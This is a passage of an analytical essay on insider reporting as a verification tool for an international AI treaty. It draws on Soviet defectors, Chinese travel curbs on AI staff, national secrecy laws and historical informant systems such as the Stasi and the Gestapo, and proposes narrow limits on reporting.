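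The claim that repression silences insiders has better support, since nobody defected from the Soviet germ-weapons programme for 17 years. Yet several of the best-known insiders who exposed secret weapons work came from the Soviet Union or Russia, including Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov. Pasechnik spoke only after reaching the West, and Mirzayanov first published as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Repression seems to have delayed their disclosures more than it prevented them. Late disclosure would be of little help to an AI treaty, because a forbidden training run may take only a month.

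Whether the repressive side gains depends on what the open side wants from the treaty. A government that obeys the rules has no violations for its citizens to expose, so it loses little by letting them report, apart from the trouble of false reports. But it learns little about a repressive rival. If inspectors start by assuming a 10 per cent chance that each country in the example is cheating, a year without reports lowers that to about 1.4 per cent for the open country but only to about 9 per cent for the closed one. The objection therefore justifies refusing to accept fewer instruments or inspections in exchange for a reporting channel, but it is a poor reason to reject the channel itself, which does not weaken the other checks.

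Portnoy cites the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and Bowen for the argument that more insiders may report from an autocracy than from a democracy. Bowen thought that idealistic researchers, who feel they belong to a universal scientific community, would be a security risk in any large secret project. A government could intimidate them or choose fanatical patriots instead, but he believed fanatics were seldom creative.

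Resentment leads to reports only if people can act on it. If 5 per cent of staff in a closed state would like to report and one in fifty of them finds a safe way to do so, one employee in a thousand reports. If only 1 per cent of staff in an open state are willing but half of them can act, five in a thousand report. Biopreparat also counts against Bowen's argument, because the Soviet government staffed a large and inventive research programme with people who kept quiet.

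### Rotblat's answer: Saddam Hussein's Iraq

Rotblat applied his proposal to Iraq under Saddam Hussein. He assumed that most nations had already signed a treaty that made reporting a legal duty. If Iraq refused to join, he argued, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and would respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. Inspectors would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

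Other countries could isolate Iraq, but they could not do the same to the United States or China, and an AI treaty without either of them would achieve little. The monitoring offices would help only if people could enter them without drawing attention, which is why visits would be compulsory. Rotblat also suggested disregarding anonymous reports and investigating each reporter's good faith before acting. This would deter hoaxes, but the people most at risk if identified would have to give their names.

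Rotblat thought reporting would work better in some countries than in others. He wanted inspectors to be much more vigilant in non-democratic countries, though he expected some scientists there to have a social conscience too. He also suggested repeating the 1958 poll in the former Soviet Union and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons. When UN inspectors later tried to interview Iraqi scientists in private, most refused, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles for them to reveal.

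### Silence, loyalty and suppression

Portnoy answered the fear of retaliation differently, arguing that evidence of a government suppressing reporters would itself indicate a violation. He said the international authority could look for such evidence through informal spot checks. He admitted that nobody could protect people from quieter pressure, such as social ostracism.

Suppression is strong evidence of cheating only where it is unusual. A repressive government may harass people who talk to foreigners whether or not it has a secret AI project. The figures below are illustrative and assume an initial 10 per cent chance that each state is cheating.

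| | Chance that it harasses a suspected reporter if it is obeying the treaty | Chance if it is cheating | Suspicion after inspectors learn of harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 5% | 60% | 57% |
| Repressive state | 80% | 95% | 12% |

Portnoy's inference would therefore work best where it is least needed. Baker and colleagues mention that if a state refuses to cooperate with verification, others could presume that it is hiding something, or the treaty could define the refusal as a violation of its procedures. The second option would work better for a repressive state if the treaty also defined harassment as a violation. Inspectors would then need to prove only that officials had punished someone for reporting, and the state could not excuse itself by pointing out that it treats everyone that way.

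Inspectors will often see neither reports nor harassment. This silence may mean that there is nothing to report, that staff are loyal, or that they are afraid. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| What inspectors could look for | Nothing to report | Loyal staff | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of minor breaches, such as late declarations | Some | Some | Few or none |
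| Reports of practice violations that staff believe are real | Some | Few | Few or none |
| Reports of serious violations from former staff who live abroad with their families | None | Few | Some |

Practice violations, which are staged to see whether staff report them, are an adaptation of Szilard's hidden bombs. They are the best way to tell a workplace with nothing to report from one whose staff stay silent out of loyalty. But staging them would require the government's help, and a government that knew about the test could tell managers to encourage reports while it lasted. The government has less control over former staff who live abroad. However, people who emigrate may have been less loyal to begin with, so their willingness to talk does not prove that their old colleagues stay silent out of fear.

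### Travel controls on Chinese AI workers

More of the people who could report an AI violation now work in China. Between 2022 and 2025, China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to figures from the think tank Carnegie China reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

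China's cabinet, the State Council, published some of the government's controls on citizens' travel in the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which was released on 31 July and took effect on 15 September. Two provisions could affect someone who wants to report. If a citizen commits an offence abroad that endangers national security and interests, the authorities may forbid the person to leave China again for six months to three years after returning. They may also bar a citizen from leaving for breaking technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that this second ban has no fixed time limit.

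An engineer who described a secret training run to inspectors at a conference in Singapore could fall under both provisions. Human Rights in China (HRIC) stresses in its *Weekly Brief* (2026) that embassies and provincial governments would help judge what a person had done abroad. Officials need not tell people about a ban if this might affect national security, so the engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

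The lawyers Song and Guan read the technology clause as requiring an actual violation, and say officials may not bar someone solely because of their occupation or employer. But a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times thinks the phrase "may endanger" lets the authorities act before any harm occurs. China's internet regulator said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). By 6 November Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban.

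The stricter controls are known only from journalists' unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the curbs covered founders, researchers and executives, but that the criteria were unclear. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the policy as an informal exit ban without judicial review. If Song and Guan are right about the regulation, the approval requirement must rest on some other rule or have no basis in any rule.

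In September Bloomberg reported that the controls now extended to families. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. The rule was not a total ban, and nobody outside the government knew whether it applied to every restricted employee's relatives. The Ukrainian site InternetUA adds that, according to two sources, officials had already told several specialists about it.

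The apparent purpose is to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. Preventing disclosures has been part of this aim for some time. In 2025 Chinese officials advised AI leaders against visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared the leaders would reveal information, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report.

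Whatever their motive, travel restrictions that keep families from leaving together make an offer of asylum much less useful. The MIRI draft would not clearly help, because it forbids restricting movement as punishment for a report, and these restrictions apply before anyone has reported anything. Negotiators could require states to let staff on the inspectors' list travel with their families, or to explain each refusal to the inspecting body. China would probably object that its rival could use those trips to recruit China's best engineers.

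### Secrecy law in China, Russia and the United States

Disclosing state secrets to foreigners is a serious crime in all three countries.

| Country | Offence | Maximum penalty | A recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations or individuals | Life in prison, or death in the gravest cases | In 2025 the state security ministry announced a death sentence for a former engineer who had sold secrets |
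| Russia | Treason, which includes helping an international organisation against Russia's security | Life in prison, since 2023 | In 2024 a court gave Alexander Shiplyuk, who led a hypersonics institute, 15 years |
| United States | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | Usually ten years for each count; life, or in some cases death, for passing it to a foreign government | In 2021 a court gave Daniel Hale 45 months for sending a reporter documents about drone strikes |

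These people did very different things, so their sentences do not show how each country would treat someone who reported a treaty violation. The Chinese engineer sold secrets for money, Hale wanted the public to read them, and Shiplyuk denied the charge. After three scientists at the institute were arrested, his colleagues protested that reviewers had repeatedly checked the scientists' papers and talks for secret information. If official clearance does not protect a researcher in Russia, a treaty's promise of protection may not seem much more reliable.

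In 2022, Russia made it a separate crime, punishable by up to eight years in prison, to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or an international organisation against the country's security. Reporting to inspectors through a confidential channel is close to what that law describes. In China, security officials can bar anyone under investigation for espionage from leaving the country.

American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence to charges of leaking defence information. Ellsberg went free in 1973 because of government misconduct, without a ruling that his leak was justified. Most AI work in the United States is unclassified, but stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Immunity covers only confidential reports made to American officials or lawyers, so an engineer who gave training records to foreign inspectors could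 not rely on it.

Democracies have also punished people for exposing treaty violations. In 1929 the Berlin magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about Germany's secret rebuilding of its air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. In 1931 a court sentenced the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Israel punished Vanunu more harshly, though he had exposed no treaty violation.

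An open society helps an insider who reports mainly after the arrest. Hale chose his own lawyer, newspapers covered his case, and his relatives kept their right to travel. These protections matter to someone deciding whether to speak, but secrecy law would deter an American engineer too. A treaty would need to change that law in every member state, including the democracies.

### When a report is plausible

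Someone inside a repressive state is most likely to report while abroad, as Pasechnik did when he defected during a trip to Paris. The reported travel approvals would make this harder, because officials would probably refuse the people who know most. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious Chinese specialists may now decide early in their careers whether to emigrate, according to InternetUA. Those who have left may be more useful than they seem, because even if they know little about new projects at first hand, they may still have friends who do. Soviet scientists told friends things that they never told an inspector.

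Foreign suppliers can report without living under the state they accuse. An engineer who installs cooling equipment or services chip-making machines may notice that a factory or data centre is larger than its owner declared. Foreign suppliers are getting fewer such opportunities as China makes more of its own equipment. New Chinese rules on foreign investment also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Foreign partners may therefore meet fewer Chinese engineers.

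Employees who think a project endangers their own families have a reason to report it even if the state threatens them. A researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would not expect to protect their child by staying silent. Few researchers may be that certain, and managers would try to keep such people off a secret project. Some who join without that fear could still develop it after seeing what a model can do.

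Public support for the treaty would make all of these people more likely to act. Pool thought no inspection scheme could succeed against a population united in deceiving the inspectors. Portnoy hoped that publicity for a treaty would weaken such unity and confuse officials in a cheating government about its real policy. Pool thought a publicity campaign should aim mainly to commit the governments that ran it, making it harder for them to cheat.

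Before anyone risks making a report, inspectors can check whether the state has publicized the duty to report. They can read the newspapers, watch the broadcasts and ask engineers during the compulsory visits whether they have heard of the duty. If hardly any have, the inspecting body should expect few reports from that country and rely on other checks.

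## When citizens are asked to report on one another

When people have a known duty to report, everyone knows that a colleague, flatmate or neighbour may report them. Portnoy described the original scheme as one in which people would report violations "by their governments and their neighbors". Its advocates wrote mostly about the governments. If most reports concerned neighbours, researchers would still be under surveillance under the treaty, but by the public instead of the state.

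### What the founders asked of citizens

Bohn's law against hiding a violation would apply to an office cleaner as well as to a minister. If 200 people knew about a secret project and one of them reported it, the other 199 would already have broken the law. The person who reported it would have broken it too if they had hesitated for six months, unless the law forgave late reports. Such a duty could therefore silence the people who most need encouragement to come forward. Confiding in a friend would also become risky, because the friend would have to either report the conversation or commit a crime.

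The duty's one advantage is that someone who reports an employer can say the law required it. Rotblat thought the duty would remove the stigma of spying on colleagues. A right to report, with firm protection, gives the same legal cover, but people who use it can't say they had no choice. Negotiators could place the duty only on the officials and executives who sign a state's declarations, since they know the most and nobody would think of them as spying on their neighbours.

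Rotblat's register, in which scientists' watchdog organisations would track specialists' jobs and publications, has a different weakness. He assumed that military laboratories would have closed or converted and that science would be open again, so a physicist who stopped publishing would stand out. But AI researchers often stop publishing when they join a private company. If the register covered the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, and 5 per cent of them changed jobs or stopped publishing in a year, the watchdogs would have 3,500 people to look into. Even if those included all 20 members of a secret project, the watchdogs would have to investigate 175 people for each member they found.

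The register is milder than the MIRI draft's monitoring of researchers, since it relies on public records and does not track anyone's movements, but it is still surveillance. Rotblat's other warning signs, such as unusual recruitment or large purchases of equipment, concern institutions. The watchdogs could look for those instead of keeping a list of names.

Portnoy hoped that Soviet citizens might be good at reporting because they had a tradition of helping to enforce the law through volunteer patrols and "comrades' courts" that tried minor offences. This tradition is poor preparation for reporting on a government, because it gave people practice in policing one another on the state's behalf.

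### East Germany's informants

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran one of the densest informant networks in history. By 1989 it had about 189,000 unofficial collaborators, one for every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. They reported on colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's estimate that 620,000 people worked undercover for the Stasi at some point. At one informant per 90 people, the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies would include about 56 informants.

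Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured the network's lasting effects on the people who had lived with it. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East German district borders. Districts had no power to make laws or policy, but each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to watch the population, so these counties could be alike in most respects and still have different numbers of informants. Simply comparing places that had many informants with places that had few could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state or where the economy was stronger.

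Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. To exclude local reasons for recruiting, they used only the part of a county's informant density that they could predict from the rest of its district. They used a survey that first questioned East Germans in June 1990 and followed them for up to 20 years, and they grouped people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation in informant density, or roughly 14 more active informants per 10,000 residents. The average county had 38 per 10,000.

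| Outcome | Effect of the increase |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower, or about 5 per cent |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

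People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics from the first years after reunification, and by the mid-1990s they also earned less. The effects weakened later and were smaller among people born in or after 1974, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi.

The findings depend heavily on comparing neighbouring counties. Across all counties, people in places with more informants were slightly more trusting, and the relationship reversed only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring pairs. Data from the 1920s and 1930s, before East Germany existed, support their method, since the paired counties did not differ systematically in turnout, unemployment or religion at that time. The self-employment result is the weakest, since it narrowly failed two stricter statistical tests. The journal version, Lichter and colleagues (2021), reaches the same overall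 conclusions.

Allowing for differences in political arrests barely changed the results. This suggests that informants damaged trust even where the state locked few people up, and that fair trials would not be enough to prevent the harm. But the Stasi's informants differed from people who call a hotline. Its officers picked them, told them to work in secret and generally turned away volunteers. The study is therefore a strong warning against letting inspectors recruit hidden sources inside laboratories, but a weaker one against publishing an address anyone can write to.

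### Grudges, fear and loyalty

The files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, are more useful as evidence on volunteers. Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, examined 825 of these files from Düsseldorf. Reports from the public started 26 per cent of the cases, more than any other source. Mann thought the true share was at least a third, because local party officials often passed on what neighbours had told them.

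Of the 213 public reports, 37 per cent arose from private conflicts and 24 per cent from loyalty to the regime. The rest had no recorded motive, so private conflicts account for about six in ten of the reports whose motive is known. Mann found that most of these accusations were knowingly false. The most common conflicts were quarrels between people in the same building. One man wrote a fake communist leaflet and hid it in his lover's sofa so that the Gestapo would arrest her husband. The Gestapo arrested both husband and wife. The forger eventually confessed, and a court sent him to prison for two and a half years.

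In another case, in 1941, the director of a metals research institute accused one of its engineers of treason for copying secret papers. The Gestapo found that the engineer had made a promising invention and that both men claimed the patent. It closed the case and gave the engineer a statement that cleared his name. Something similar could easily happen in an AI laboratory.

Soviet citizens also denounced one another, and many denounced their bosses. In *A Little Swine*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick describes letters in which ordinary people accused their bosses of embezzling, bullying or taking bribes. She thinks these were even more common than the accusations of disloyalty that Communists made against each other. Writing such a letter was risky, because the authorities might send it back to the boss's own district. The letters are the nearest Soviet equivalent to reporting a state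 project to inspectors, and any channel that returns reports to the people they accuse carries the same risk.

Historians disagree about people's main motive for denouncing others. Fitzpatrick cites the sociologist Jan Gross, who argued that denunciation let individuals use the state's power to settle private grievances. Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, considers fear the strongest motive under Stalin.

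People's motives for accusing others depend on what the authorities do to those who stay silent. Bergemann (2017) showed this in *Denunciation and Social Control*, using accusations that villagers in northern Spain made to the Inquisition between 1486 and 1502. At first, Jewish converts to Christianity had a period, usually 30 days, to escape the worst punishments by confessing and naming others. From 1500 the inquisitors still invited accusations but offered nothing in return.

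While the pressure lasted, 46 per cent of the accusations concerned Jewish practices, which the inquisitors most wanted to hear about, compared with 27 per cent afterwards. A quarter of the earlier accusations named someone who was already dead, which satisfied the inquisitors without hurting a living neighbour, compared with only 5 per cent of the later ones. Once the pressure ended, people were more likely to accuse somebody from their own village. Bergemann had to infer motives from these patterns because the records do not include them, and other things may have changed over the same years.

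If the pattern holds more widely, Bohn's plan and a purely voluntary one would fail in different ways. People who feared prosecution for silence under Bohn's plan would name whoever the authorities already suspected, while volunteers would more often name someone they disliked.

### Three recent programmes

In 2002 the Bush administration proposed the Terrorism Information and Prevention System, or Operation TIPS, to recruit lorry drivers, postal workers, meter readers and others as "extra eyes and ears for law enforcement", a phrase Fitzpatrick quotes from the plan. These workers see into homes that the police would need a warrant to enter. The government planned to start with a million workers in ten cities. Critics from both parties objected, and Congress banned the programme that November.

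China has gone much further. Its counter-espionage law obliges citizens to report spying, and rules from 2022 offer 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more for the most valuable tips. A 2023 revision extended the law to any documents or data concerning national security and interests. An AI treaty would clash with this system. If an engineer went to the inspectors' office to report a violation, a colleague who saw the visit could report the engineer as a spy and ask for a reward.

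A Texas law that took effect in September 2021 leaves enforcement to private lawsuits. Almost anyone can sue a person who performs an abortion, or helps with one, after a doctor could detect cardiac activity, usually at about six weeks. Plaintiffs who win receive at least $10,000 and their legal costs, but defendants who win cannot recover their own. Abortions in Texas fell by about half in the first month, although hardly anyone had sued. In 2025 the state allowed similar suits against suppliers of abortion pills, with a minimum award of $100,000.

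The drop in Texas shows that private enforcement can change behaviour even when few people sue. A right to sue over banned AI research might also deter lawful research that resembles it. A university could decide that a study of efficient training methods was not worth the risk of a lawsuit, even if it expected to win.

### What separates treaty reporting from informing

In *Denunciation as a subject of historical research*, Gellately stresses how hard it is to define denunciation so that it excludes similar behaviour, such as American whistleblowing. The schemes in this section differ in several ways that affect how much harm they do. The last row describes a deliberately narrow version of treaty reporting.

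| Scheme | Whom people report | Right or duty | What they may report | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips to the Gestapo | Often neighbours, relatives or colleagues | A duty for officials from 1937 | Almost any dissent | The Gestapo and political courts |
| Operation TIPS | People whom workers met on their rounds | A right | Anything suspicious | Police and federal agents |
| China's rewards for reporting spies | Anyone | A duty | Threats to national security, broadly defined | State security and the courts |
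| Texas abortion law | Doctors and people who help them | A right, with a bounty | One defined act | Civil courts |
| Bohn's and Rotblat's plans | Governments and other violators | A duty | Any violation of the treaty | An international body and national courts |
| Narrow treaty reporting | States, companies and other organisations | A right | Listed serious violations | International inspectors |

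The power of the accused probably matters most, because it determines how much harm a mistake does. If inspectors wrongly suspect a government, it loses a few days and perhaps some secrets, while a student they wrongly suspect may lose a university place or a visa. A powerful target can also retaliate, which discourages people from making accusations lightly.

A clear definition and an independent judge are not enough. The Texas law has both, but doctors still stopped performing procedures because losing a single case could cost them so much. Under the law's rule on legal costs, someone who sues without good reason also risks little, while the person they sue has to pay legal costs even after winning.

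The philosopher Judith Shklar thought democracies could avoid this problem. According to Fitzpatrick, she argued that informing is right under trustworthy governments because a decent legal system protects the innocent. Fitzpatrick replies that Britain and the United States removed some of the usual safeguards for terrorism suspects after 2001. Officials might also treat a suspected builder of superintelligence as too dangerous for an ordinary trial. An AI treaty would have to operate in China as well as the United States, so its protections for the accused should not depend on the quality of local courts.

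### Four reports under an AI ban

An employee who reports a secret state project to the inspectors fits the narrow model well. The accused is far more powerful than the reporter, the violation is serious, and foreign inspectors can examine the site. Informing poses little danger here, except to colleagues. The inspectors need to know where the project is and what it does, but usually not who else worked on it.

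A student who reports a classmate's experiment at home is much closer to an informant. The experiment is probably legal. Baker and colleagues treat one high-end gaming card as equal to about a third of an H100. At that rate, the card would need about 2.4 years to perform the 10²² operations above which the MIRI draft requires approval. The classmate might still be breaking the draft's research rules, which forbid certain methods regardless of the computer's size. But another student would seldom be able to tell, and the report would probably go to a domestic agency with the power to punish.

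Many innocent people could be reported. If ten million people experimented with AI at home, and one in a thousand were reported each year, there would be 10,000 tips a year. If ten were true, 9,990 people would have been wrongly suspected. Excluding home experiments would protect them but would miss a gifted researcher working alone. A treaty could reduce that risk by accepting reports from members of any organised project, even one with five people and ordinary computers. The classmate could also take a worrying discovery to the secure office that the MIRI draft proposes for accidental findings, without being accused of anything.

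A company that reports a rival has a private motive. Business competition motivated six of the Düsseldorf reports, and an AI developer could use inspectors to delay a competitor's launch or learn what it is working on. But a competitor may also be the first to notice that a new model is too capable for the computing power its maker has declared. Inspectors should judge such a report by its evidence, not its motive. They should also tell the reporting company nothing about what they find, and publish how many of each company's reports prove baseless.

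The last case is a pattern of tips against foreign-born researchers, who are a large part of the AI workforce and whom people may suspect of secretly working for their country of birth. In Nazi Germany, members of the public volunteered much of what the Gestapo knew about Germans' friendships with Polish workers. In data that Gellately collected and the University of Oregon reproduces, voluntary reports are the largest source in almost all of three regions. Weyland (2024), in *"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness*, describes dozens of files on Ruhr residents with Polish roots whom others had accused of loyalty to Poland.

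Suppose 40 per cent of a country's AI researchers were born abroad and 80 per cent of the tips were about them. A foreign-born researcher would then be six times as likely to be reported as a native-born colleague. If 1 per cent of the tips about each group were true, 1,000 tips would expose eight violations by foreign-born researchers and two by the others. The public might conclude that foreigners cheat more, and send in more tips about them. Inspectors could test that belief by checking some projects at random, because random checks do not depend on whom people suspect.

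The bias would also leave the treaty with fewer witnesses. Researchers who have left a repressive country are less likely to pass on what they hear from friends there if their colleagues are already reporting them as spies.

### Limits on reporting, and how they could erode

A treaty could keep reporting narrow with a few firm rules:

- Everyone has a right to report, but only the officials and executives who sign declarations have a duty to.
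- The inspecting body accepts reports about organisations, or about training runs and chip clusters above a fixed size, and deletes the rest.
- A report has to describe conduct, such as an undeclared site or a false record. A person's origin, opinions or friendships do not count.
- Inspectors give a name to the police only when they have their own evidence of a serious violation.
- A person who comes under investigation learns what the accusation is, can answer it with a lawyer's help, and receives compensation and a written clearance if it was wrong.
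- People who knowingly lie face a penalty, and those who make honest mistakes do not.

The rule that the accused should be told the accusation conflicts with protecting the accuser. The Inquisition kept the time and place of an alleged offence vague so that the accused could not work out who had reported them, but this also made it very hard for them to defend themselves. Inspectors can usually meet both aims by using a report only to decide where to look, so that the accused responds to the evidence the inspectors find there.

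Penalties for lying help less than they seem to, because officials must prove that the person lied. The man with the leaflet went to prison only because he confessed. Fitzpatrick mentions a Chicago man who admitted inventing a story that his relatives planned to blow up the Sears Tower. Very harsh penalties would also frighten honest people who were not quite sure what they had seen, so preventing harm to the accused is more important than punishing the accuser.

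Critics can argue that these limits would not last. Their strongest reason is that, as algorithms improved, negotiators would have to keep lowering the MIRI draft's threshold for regulated clusters, which starts at about 48 gaming cards. If the threshold fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would be 16 cards after one year, about five after two, and fewer than two after three. By the middle of the fourth year, a single card would be enough. A rule written for data centres would then apply to students with one gaming card in their bedrooms, and so encourage reports about them, even though nobody had decided that it should.

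Politics could have the same effect. Texas extended its method within four years, and China widened its definition of spying soon after it introduced national rewards. Fear can spread accusations even without new laws. Fitzpatrick recalls the panic over child abuse in the 1980s and early 1990s, when people made thousands of accusations against nursery staff, most of them baseless. A serious accident with an AI system could prompt similar accusations against anyone who owned a lot of computer hardware.

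Operation TIPS is evidence on the other side, because public objections stopped it within months. But the defeat was only partial. Fitzpatrick lists official websites where officials were soon asking Americans and Britons for tips about terrorism and benefit fraud. The objections worked because newspapers could print them and legislators could act on them, which would be much harder in China.

Negotiators could slow the erosion by separating what the treaty forbids from what the inspecting body accepts reports about. The MIRI draft lets a technical body redraw the categories of restricted research, and each change would automatically widen what people could report. If member states had to hold a new vote before extending reporting, they could forbid small experiments without inviting people to inform on those who run them.

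The limits above would bind only the inspectors, not governments. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have its own agency to penalise violations, and the limits would not stop that agency from opening a hotline. A government that already pays people to report spies would only have to extend the payments to reports of AI research.
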